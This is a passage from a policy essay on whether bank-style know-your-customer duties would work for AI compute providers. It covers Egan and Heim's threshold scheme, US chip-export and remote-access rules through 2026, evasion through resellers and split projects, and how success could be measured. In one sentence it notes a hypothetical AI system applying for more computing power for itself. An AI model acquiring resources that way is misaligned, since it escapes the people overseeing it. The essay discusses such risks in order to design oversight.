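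Following banks for longer would help separate the two explanations. If weak supervision is the main problem, banks should still be doing better several years after an inspection, and banks that have paid a large fine should break the rules less often than before. Banks should also improve at things the inspectors didn't look at. If the conflict of interest is the main problem, banks should improve mostly where inspectors are looking and get worse again after the inspectors leave.

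A regulator could test whether inspections improve banks' checks by inspecting randomly chosen banks, then sending undercover applicants to both these and uninspected banks two years later. If a third of replies from uninspected banks failed to ask for the real owner's identity and inspections cut that to a sixth, the test would need about 105 replies from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If banks answered as rarely as in the email experiment, the regulator would need to approach about 460 in each group.

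The United States may soon have some evidence on the effect of loosening enforcement, if FinCEN's proposed limits become final. If banks' checks then got worse, that would suggest the threat of penalties had been improving them. The number of reports would be a poor measure, because the rules are partly meant to change what banks report. Undercover applications would work better, but only if someone sends the first batch before the rules take effect.

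## What compute providers would be asked to enforce

A compute provider with a duty like the banks' would have to identify its customers, track how much computing each one uses, and report or refuse some of them. The policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a detailed plan for this in 2023. American law has since taken up parts of the idea, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy.

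### Why large AI projects need data centers

To train a large AI model, a developer runs one calculation on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so developers want them close together with very fast connections. Few developers can afford to build such a cluster, so most rent one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had enough power for a large training run, and only a minority of those held AI chips. A customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to ask well in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about a big project before it starts.

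Running a finished model on a large scale also takes a data center. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) fills 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least eight chips, and a service with millions of users needs many copies. But the copies don't have to exchange data, so a company can spread them over many sites more easily than it can spread a training run. Egan and Heim's scheme covers training and leaves large-scale use for later.

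### Limits a provider might enforce

The simplest limit is a ban on named customers. The US government's Entity List, for example, names foreign companies and people that exporters need a license to supply with controlled goods. Rules could require a provider to refuse anyone on such a list. The provider would have difficulty recognizing a listed company that applies through a stand-in, as the cocaine wholesaler did with the cousin.

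A limit can also depend on how much computing a customer uses. Above a threshold, the provider might have to report the customer, or the customer might need a government license to continue. The provider has to keep a running total of each customer's use, and a customer who rents from several providers can stay below the threshold at each one.

Governments could also agree to cap the amount of computing anyone may use to train a model. Providers would then have to stop every customer who reached the cap, including reputable companies that had passed every identity check. The cap would have to apply in every country with large data centers. No governments seem to have agreed on one.

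### Egan and Heim's scheme, step by step

Egan and Heim would set the scheme's threshold as a total number of calculations. They suggested starting at about the number used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model that cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold in 2023, so ordinary cloud customers would notice no change.

Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can easily work out how much computation a customer has used. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the outside estimates for GPT-4, and each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A customer would reach the threshold after about 14 million chip-hours, which is 58 days on 10,000 chips or 19 months on 1,000. The provider would get a warning at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off a customer who reached it without passing the checks.

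The computing a customer is billed for includes experiments as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim think the whole project may use two to four times as much computing as the final run alone. A customer could therefore reach the threshold with a model whose final run used only a quarter to a half of the threshold amount.

A fixed threshold would also go out of date. In 2023 the computing used for training was doubling every six to twelve months. If that continued for three years, the largest runs would now use 8 to 64 times as much, and a threshold set at GPT-4's level would cover many more developers. Better algorithms, however, let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing and stay under the threshold. Egan and Heim want the government to review the number regularly with the industry. They also accept that the scheme would miss some dangerous models, such as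 small specialized ones that could help design chemical weapons.

The provider would then check the customer's identity by collecting its incorporation papers, the names of its directors, and details of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who own at least a quarter of the company or have substantial control over it. It would compare these with government registries. It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, whether the customer planned to rent it to others. Egan and Heim mention one kind of applicant that banks haven't had to worry about, an AI system trying to get more computing power for itself, and say providers should make sure each customer is a real legal entity.

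The provider would then keep records of every customer it approved or refused for computing above the threshold. It would also keep watching for warning signs, such as a customer using far more computing than its stated project should need, or appearing to train a model after saying it only wanted to run a finished one.

Officials would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report matching customers to the government. The profiles might include companies on a sanctions list, companies with no clear source of money, and customers who asked for much more computing power than the best current models require. Providers would need to use less judgment than banks, which have to decide for themselves what looks suspicious. But providers would still have to decide what counts as "strong links" to a country of concern, which is one of the proposed signs.

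The last step is refusing service. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would need a license to supply computing above the threshold to anyone on the Entity List, and the government could order them to pause or end service to a customer who broke the rules. Officials could later add conditions, such as proof that a developer follows certain safety practices.

They argued against cutting off all Chinese customers. American officials can't recall a chip once it is in China or see what it is being used for, but a provider can measure rented computing and switch it off. A complete ban might also push Chinese companies to build their own chips or rent elsewhere, where American officials would see less.

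### What they took from banking

Egan and Heim studied banking for ways to get firms to comply, but did not examine whether compliance had reduced laundering. They note that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks obeyed them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, though customers also became more evasive. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing to impose serious penalties from the start. They also suggest paying employees who report violations, as the United States does in banking.

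Egan and Heim expect customers to copy people who split up cash deposits to avoid detection. An AI developer could divide a big project into smaller ones or rent from several providers under different names. Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists, but competitors who share such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim therefore want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. They also point to cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

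Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal requirement for companies to report their owners, due to start in January 2024, would make it harder for customers to use shell companies to hide who they were. American companies are now exempt from it, so a provider would have to rely more on what the customer chose to disclose. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials themselves investigate some customers, which is more practical with a few dozen customers than with millions.

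They proposed a high threshold partly because of the cost of bank compliance, for which they cite a LexisNexis estimate. They expected the burden to fall on a few large providers that could afford it, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. For the longer term, they proposed an international body like FATF to align the rules, since customers could otherwise move to countries without such rules.

### What a provider can see

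In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. Customers want a provider to protect their models from theft, but in the other three roles the provider works for the state and may have to act against them.

How much a provider can verify depends on what it can see without reading the customer's data. Heim and colleagues say that providers already have most of what they need to work out how much computing a job used and roughly what type of job it is, such as large-scale training or inference (running a finished model). They can get the amount from the bill, but they have to infer the type from clues like how many chips the customer ordered and how they are connected. Traffic inside the data center may also help, because chips training a model together exchange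 far more data than chips answering separate users.

None of this reveals the customer's purpose. A company training a model to design medicines and one training a model to write malicious code could order the same chips for the same number of weeks. The provider can ask, but Egan and Heim admit that the answer is difficult to verify. Cloud contracts promise confidentiality, and some providers sell "confidential computing," which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Egan and Heim would keep those privacy protections, partly because they expect the industry to fight any rule that weakened them. After 14 million chip-hours, a provider might be fairly sure that a customer had trained a very large model, but would have only the customer's word for what the model was meant to do.

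### American law in December 2026

The United States still doesn't seem to have a general rule that makes compute providers check who their customers are. It came closest in January 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published the proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal drew on President Trump's 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers and President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

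According to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers ran their own identification programs. Providers would also have had to report certain transactions involving large AI models that someone could use for cyberattacks. American customers would not have faced the same identity checks.

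Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and BIS appears never to have issued a final version. Microsoft, which would have to do much of the checking, has supported a customer-screening requirement since 2023. In December 2026 its president, Brad Smith, was still pressing the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report questionable behavior, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

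The customer checks that have become law are conditions on chip exports. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must certify that the recipient will run "rigorous" KYC checks to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The recipient will often be a Chinese data center, so the United States is relying on a foreign firm to screen customers for it.

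BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate can hardly include the time needed to check customers. FinCEN's estimate of the work behind a suspicious activity report had a similar omission.

A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It covers overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who sends advanced chips to such a data center, knowing how it will use them, needs a license. If a data center takes on these customers after it has the chips, its owner or operator may need a license. The Bureau expects data centers to investigate their customers, including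 any indirect Chinese ownership. Unlike Egan and Heim's plan, the rule covers every large Chinese customer, including those not on the Entity List.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take about two years to do as much computing as GPT-4 needed. The rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. It also measures how much computing power customers can use at once, regardless of how long they use it.

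The rule adds together a company's sites if the company has networked them to work as one, so it can't avoid the limit by dividing customers' work among them. A customer who rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected companies might still stay below the limit.

The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online stores and social media companies. To apply this exemption, a data center has to know what its customer's chips are doing, which is what providers find hardest to verify. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS is taking public comments until January 19.

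Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not previously treat renting out computing power as an export. The November rule avoids this limitation by regulating the chips, which do cross borders. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside the rule because those chips never left the United States.

Congress has considered closing that gap with a bill that would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology much as it controls exports, according to the text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Senators had introduced their own version in December 2025. The think tank IAPS criticizes that version in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* for defining cloud services too narrowly. The House bill was still moving through Congress in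 late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). The bill would let BIS impose duties on providers, but BIS would still have to write the rules.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, asks less of providers. It would let them voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Two House members, one from each party, introduced it in June 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

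### When the provider is also the developer

All these plans assume that one company rents computing power to another, but some leading AI developers own their data centers. Google trains its Gemini models on its own machines and rents out others through Google Cloud, so if the duty covered its own models, Google would be checking itself. Meta also trains models in its own data centers.

Other developers rent computing power from their own investors. Microsoft, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A provider that cut off a developer it partly owned would lose a very large customer and damage its own investment, whereas the bank in the car-wash case would have lost some fees by closing the cousin's account.

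Egan and Heim noticed part of this problem. They suggest that a company that passes the threshold on its own computers should monitor itself and keep the same records, but say the idea needs more research. They also doubt existing powers would be enough, since Trump's 2021 order covers only companies that sell computing services to others. They think the president would probably have to issue a new order to cover developers that train in their own data centers.

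## Whether the banking record predicts the result for compute providers

Banks have had to police money laundering for half a century, and their record has led to two opposite predictions about compute providers. The skeptical prediction is that providers' checks would be expensive and stop few forbidden AI projects, just as banks' checks are expensive and stop little criminal money. The hopeful prediction is that providers' checks would work much better than banks' because providers have few large customers and can measure what each one uses.

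Most published authors are hopeful about customer checks by compute providers. Egan and Heim argue for them on practical grounds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes ways to pause AI development, calls applying customer checks to computing "a natural extension of its success in finance." Pol, and Nazzari and Reuter, dispute that the checks succeeded in finance, but they wrote about banks, and nobody seems to have published the full skeptical case for compute. Comparisons below that name no author are extrapolated from the banking evidence, and the worked examples use invented numbers.

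### How rare violations are

In the payments example, less than 1 percent of the bank's alerts were right. Suppose instead that 200 customers rent enough computing to fall under a rule, and that 2 of them are violators. A check that catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful customers would flag, on average, 1.8 violators and about 2 lawful customers, so nearly half of its flags would be right.

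The improvement comes from assuming that one customer in 100 is a violator, compared with one payment in 10,000. Nobody knows the real rate, but if only one large customer in 10,000 broke the rules, less than 1 percent of the flags would be correct, as with payments, and in most years there would be no violators.

Having only 200 customers also makes false alarms manageable. Officials could use a much stricter check that caught 99 percent of violators and wrongly flagged 20 percent of lawful customers. That would produce about 42 flags a year, few enough for a small team to investigate each one. A bank that flagged 20 percent of lawful payments would have to review almost 200,000 of every million.

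Officials could even investigate every customer. The most expensive suspicious activity reports in GAO's study took about 80 hours each. At the FDIC's rate for a compliance officer, spending 80 hours on each of 200 customers would cost about $1.3 million a year. A single customer who uses 14 million chip-hours, roughly enough to train GPT-4, would pay $28 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. So the skeptical prediction of "great cost" doesn't apply to compute providers, as long as the rule covers only very large customers.

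### What the provider can see

A provider can enforce a limit on the amount of computing more easily than a bank can find criminal money, because the provider already measures computing use for billing and can see from that measurement whether a customer has exceeded the limit. The bank in the car-wash case knew how much cash the cousin deposited, but the amount didn't show whether the cash came from crime.

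The evidence from crypto exchanges also suggests that firms do better at duties that outsiders can easily check. A regulator can compare a provider's count of chip-hours with its bills. The regulator would have more trouble checking whether the provider had correctly judged that a customer had "strong links" to a country of concern.

Rules about what a customer does with the computing are harder to enforce. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected providers to rely on customers to report sensitive matters such as how they test their models for safety, and thought it unclear whether the information would be good enough for officials to judge the risk. A bank can at least see who pays whom, but a provider may see little more than how much a customer spends.

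The customer may also be renting on behalf of someone else. Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* reports that the company's unusual global footprint has led people to ask whether it is a front for the Chinese government.

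That is only a suspicion, and the rentals may have been legal. When BIS issued its November rule on remote access, it also made claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. Even so, a supplier who looked only at Megaspeed's papers would have learned little about who used the chips, just as the bank learned nothing about the wholesaler from the cousin's passport. If some of the 200 customers on a supplier's list are resellers, there could be many more users than the list shows.

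Officials who look at the whole market could catch some of what individual providers miss. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment they sent to BIS, suggested that American providers report every six months how much computing they rent to each region. A sudden rise in small rentals could mean customers were splitting up large projects to stay under the threshold. The reports would give only totals, so the government would learn nothing about individual lawful customers.

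### How bad one miss is

When a bank misses one launderer, catching the next one is still worthwhile, so it makes some sense to judge banks by an average, such as the share of criminal money the authorities seize. Some limits on computing can be judged the same way. If a foreign army gains a little from each extra chip it rents, a rule that halves the number of chips it rents probably does about half as much good as one that stops the rentals entirely.

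An average is a poor measure for a limit that nobody must ever break, such as a ban on training a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. In the example with two violators, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, if misses are independent. If two new violators appear every year, that chance rises to 65 percent over five years. To keep the yearly chance below 1 percent, the check would have to catch about 99.5 percent of violators.

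Misses may well not be independent. If both violators use the same kind of front company, the check might catch both or neither. The chance of any miss would then be only 10 percent, but a miss would let both violators through.

The same problem affects a second check. Suppose officials repeat the provider's work using other evidence, such as tax records or intelligence, and also catch 90 percent of violators. Only 1 percent would then get past both checks, and the yearly chance of missing at least one of the two violators would fall to about 2 percent. But if the officials rely on the same forged papers as the provider, the second check adds almost nothing.

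A provider does have more time to act than a bank. The car wash's $46,000 left the account weeks before the bank filed its report. Training that takes 14 million chip-hours would run for 58 days on 10,000 chips, and the provider could stop it on any of those days. Missing the early signs is therefore less serious, as long as the provider catches the training before it ends. After that, the customer has the trained model as a file that it can copy and run elsewhere, and the provider can't get it back.

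### Where forbidden work could move

A large AI project is harder to move across a border than money, because it needs thousands of chips, a building and a great deal of electricity. Rules for just three companies would also cover much of the market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the $180 billion market for rented cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. But a violator would need only one provider that the rules don't cover.

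Governments also have some power over places with weak rules, because few companies make advanced chips. Egan and Heim note that the United States could refuse to export chips to countries or companies that don't take part. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. FATF's grey list puts similar pressure on countries with weak banking controls.

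So far, though, much of the restricted demand has shifted to other sources. After the United States limited chip sales to China, Chinese companies rented chips in other countries. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. If the next data centers for Chinese customers are built in a country outside these five, the result will resemble the increase in laundering in the United States when Caribbean tax havens tightened their rules.

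Grunewald's estimate doesn't show whether the chip controls worked, because it doesn't include how much computing power China would have had without them. Suppose China has 100 units of computing power and got 48 of them by smuggling or renting. The controls halved its computing power if it would otherwise have had 200 units, but made no difference to the total if it would have had 100 anyway. Similarly, a low interception rate doesn't show whether banking controls deter a lot of crime or none.

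One company's refusal may not achieve much either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed resisted inspections (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff (reported in Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Bans on named customers have sometimes failed too. Records show that blacklisted Chinese universities obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, 2026).

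A customer refused by one provider can apply to another. If three providers each catch 90 percent of violators but don't share their refusals, a persistent violator has a 27 percent chance of getting in somewhere. With ten providers, the chance is 65 percent. If every provider honors the first refusal, the chance stays at 10 percent. Competitors that share customer information may break antitrust law, but Heim and Egan suggest that reporting only to the government could reduce that problem.

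### What the provider gains by looking away

The car wash was worth about $2,000 a year to its bank. At a 30 percent profit margin, a customer who pays $28 million for computing might bring the provider $8.4 million in profit. If regulators discover one in ten cases of deliberate neglect, a fine has to exceed $84 million to make that neglect unprofitable.

Chip sellers face even larger temptations. If a company kept half of $4.6 billion in sales as profit and expected a one in three chance of being caught, only a penalty above $6.9 billion would remove the financial incentive to make those sales. TD Bank's penalty was a little over $3 billion. This example only illustrates the stakes, and by Huang's account Nvidia gave up the customer.

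Refusing a customer costs a provider much less when chips are scarce, because it can rent the same chips to the next customer in line. Egan and Heim wrote when customers had to request large numbers of chips well in advance. If providers later build more data centers than they can fill, each refusal will leave chips idle, and providers will be more tempted to overlook problems. Good behavior during a shortage would therefore be weak evidence of how providers would behave in a glut.

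Big providers also have reputations to protect, but this may not make them comply. Policymakers expected reputation to restrain banks, yet investors hardly punished banks for breaking the rules. *Toward a Global Regime* cites the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank to show how seriously authorities can enforce customer checks. The fine came only after ten years of failures, so it also shows how long a firm can neglect those checks before it is punished.

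*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, notes that plans of this kind depend on providers cooperating with the authorities. It suggests routine inspections and "challenge" inspections, which in arms control are usually inspections a government demands because it suspects a violation. Italy's supervisors inspected 44 percent of the banks in one sample within two years. If only 20 companies could rent out enough chips for a very large project, officials could inspect all of them every year.

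But an inspector has to understand what the provider is doing. Bank supervisors have had decades to learn how banks work. Egan and Heim worry that compute providers know much more about the technology than officials do, and that officials who depend on the industry for expertise may come to serve its interests. They suggest bringing in outside researchers and officials from places with more experience of regulating AI.

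### Whether anyone could tell that the rule works

It should be possible to count most advanced chips, unlike the world's criminal money. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal that chip makers and sellers report every transfer. Suppose they report sending a million chips to a region, and data center operators there can account for 920,000. Officials would then know that 80,000 were unaccounted for. Some of those might be broken or in storage, but the gap would be a far better starting point than a laundering estimate made by multiplying drug sales by four.

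Governments don't seem to have such a count yet. Judging by EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), BIS apparently gave no figure for how much computing restricted companies were renting when it announced its November rule. If Chinese companies rent less from overseas data centers next year, officials may be unable to show it.

Counting chips also doesn't show whether a rule prevents harm. If a rule is meant to prevent a rare disaster, there would probably be no disaster next year with or without it. Even violations could be too rare to learn from. Suppose a rule cuts violations from two a year to one, and every violation eventually comes to light. Because the yearly numbers would vary by chance, an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement would require about 23 years of records from before the rule and another 23 from after it. Compute providers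 would be easier to audit than banks, but the benefit of their policing could be just as hard to measure.

### When the same capability takes less computing

All the examples with 200 customers assume that dangerous projects need a lot of computing power. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below or far above their threshold, which would leave few doubtful cases near it.

The gap in customer size was already becoming less useful by 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported at the end of 2024 that it had trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, a fifth of the 14 million assumed for GPT-4. V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on many tests, yet it would have fallen below a threshold set at GPT-4's level in 2023.

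Even about 760 H200 chips, the limit under the November 2026 rule, could supply 2.8 million chip-hours in about five months. A customer within the limit could therefore still train a model on the scale of V3, if it were as skilled as V3's developer and used the chips as efficiently.

Now suppose that the computing needed for a dangerous capability halves every year. To keep covering it, officials halve the threshold every year, and the number of customers above the threshold doubles each time. The check is as accurate as before, and there are still only two violators:

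| Years later | Customers covered | Lawful customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2 | 48 percent |
| 3 | 1,600 | 16 | 10 percent |
| 5 | 6,400 | 64 | 3 percent |
| Between 6 and 7 | 20,000 | 200 | 0.9 percent |

In the last row, the flags are about as unreliable as the alerts in the payments example. Spending 80 hours investigating every customer would cost about $129 million a year instead of $1.3 million. Providers would have a reason to spend less time on each customer, and lawful customers would have more trouble renting chips.

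If the number of violators grew in proportion to the number of customers, there would be 200 violators among the 20,000. Nearly half of the flags would still be right, but the check would miss about 20 violators a year. Missing that many might be acceptable for a rule meant to slow down a rival country, but it would make the check useless for enforcing a limit that nobody must ever break.

A rule can keep covering only a few customers if its aim is to watch whoever is training the largest models in the world, because officials can raise the threshold as those projects grow. But keeping a particular capability out of everyone's hands requires covering more customers over time, since that capability gets cheaper each year.

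Running models already resembles banking more than training them does. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the few identifiable customers who sign up for long training jobs with the huge number of small requests, often sent by software, that finished models receive. It also describes an argument that controls on big cloud companies are partly obsolete because of efficient open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Someone who downloads such a model can skip most of the training and may not need a big provider to run it.

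The argument is strongest for dangers that downloadable models already pose. A provider can't prevent the training of a model that is already public. Checks would still matter for more capable models that nobody has released, and for projects that need to run thousands of copies of a model at once.

### Lessons for writing the duty

Before the duty begins, officials should choose measures of success and record a baseline. Nobody did this for laundering, and economists still argue about whether it fell. For compute providers, the measures could be the number of chips that nobody can account for and the share of undercover customers whom providers catch.

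There is still time to do this for the November rule, because data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have until February to get a license. BIS could ask each applicant how much computing it was supplying to those customers on the day before the rule took effect. The total would be too low, since some data centers won't apply, but it would give BIS a baseline for later years.

Providers also need feedback on their reports. Banks rarely learned which of their reports were useful, so they couldn't safely stop filing the useless ones. If providers filed a few dozen reports a year, an official could reply to each one and explain whether the suspicion was correct. Companies that voluntarily reported misuse under the proposed Cloud Security Act would probably learn little unless someone replied.

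Officials can test providers' checks by sending undercover customers. Researchers did this with banks and found that many failed to ask for the real owner's identity. If providers catch all of the first 29 undercover customers, officials can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 90 percent of such customers. With 20 providers, that means one or two tests each. Showing with the same confidence that they catch at least 99.5 percent would take 598 successes in a row, or about 30 tests per provider, and by then the staff would probably recognize the testers. Officials can therefore use this method to check whether ordinary checks are good, but not to prove that a limit is nearly unbreakable.

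The tests should include lawful customers too. Otherwise a provider could pass by refusing everyone who looked unfamiliar, and a startup from a poor country might be unable to rent chips.

Somebody should record the costs from the first day, including the hours spent on customers the provider never reports, which FinCEN's estimate for banks left out. In 2024 the Commerce Department asked cloud companies what its proposed customer checks would cost them, Allison and Triolo wrote, but it seems never to have finished the rule. A provider that starts with 200 customers could log the hours each check took, how long each lawful customer waited, and how many it turned away. That would be much more reliable than asking a thousand managers to estimate their spending decades later.

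Duties should also end if nobody uses the results. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981) reviewed the first ten years of bank reporting in the United States. It found that investigators didn't use the reports widely and that nobody knew how useful they could be. GAO called the next two or three years crucial and believed the reporting requirements should be repealed if the Treasury could not then show that the reports were worth their cost.

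Under GAO's approach, the Treasury would have had until about 1984 to prove the reports' worth. Instead, Congress kept the requirements, and critics have had to prove them worthless, which is very hard with so little data.

Repeal in 1984 might have been a mistake, though. Regulators were not yet enforcing the rules, so GAO's deadline would have come before the duty had been properly tried. A law for compute providers could avoid this by ending each reporting duty, say, five years after inspections begin unless the legislature votes to renew it.

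If lawmakers voted on each duty separately, they could, for example, let the reports on smaller customers lapse if officials never opened them, and keep the reports on the largest projects. How often officials use the reports would be a poor test for a limit meant to prevent one rare disaster, because five years without a disaster are likely whether or not the checks work. Renewal of that kind of duty should depend on how many undercover customers the providers catch.
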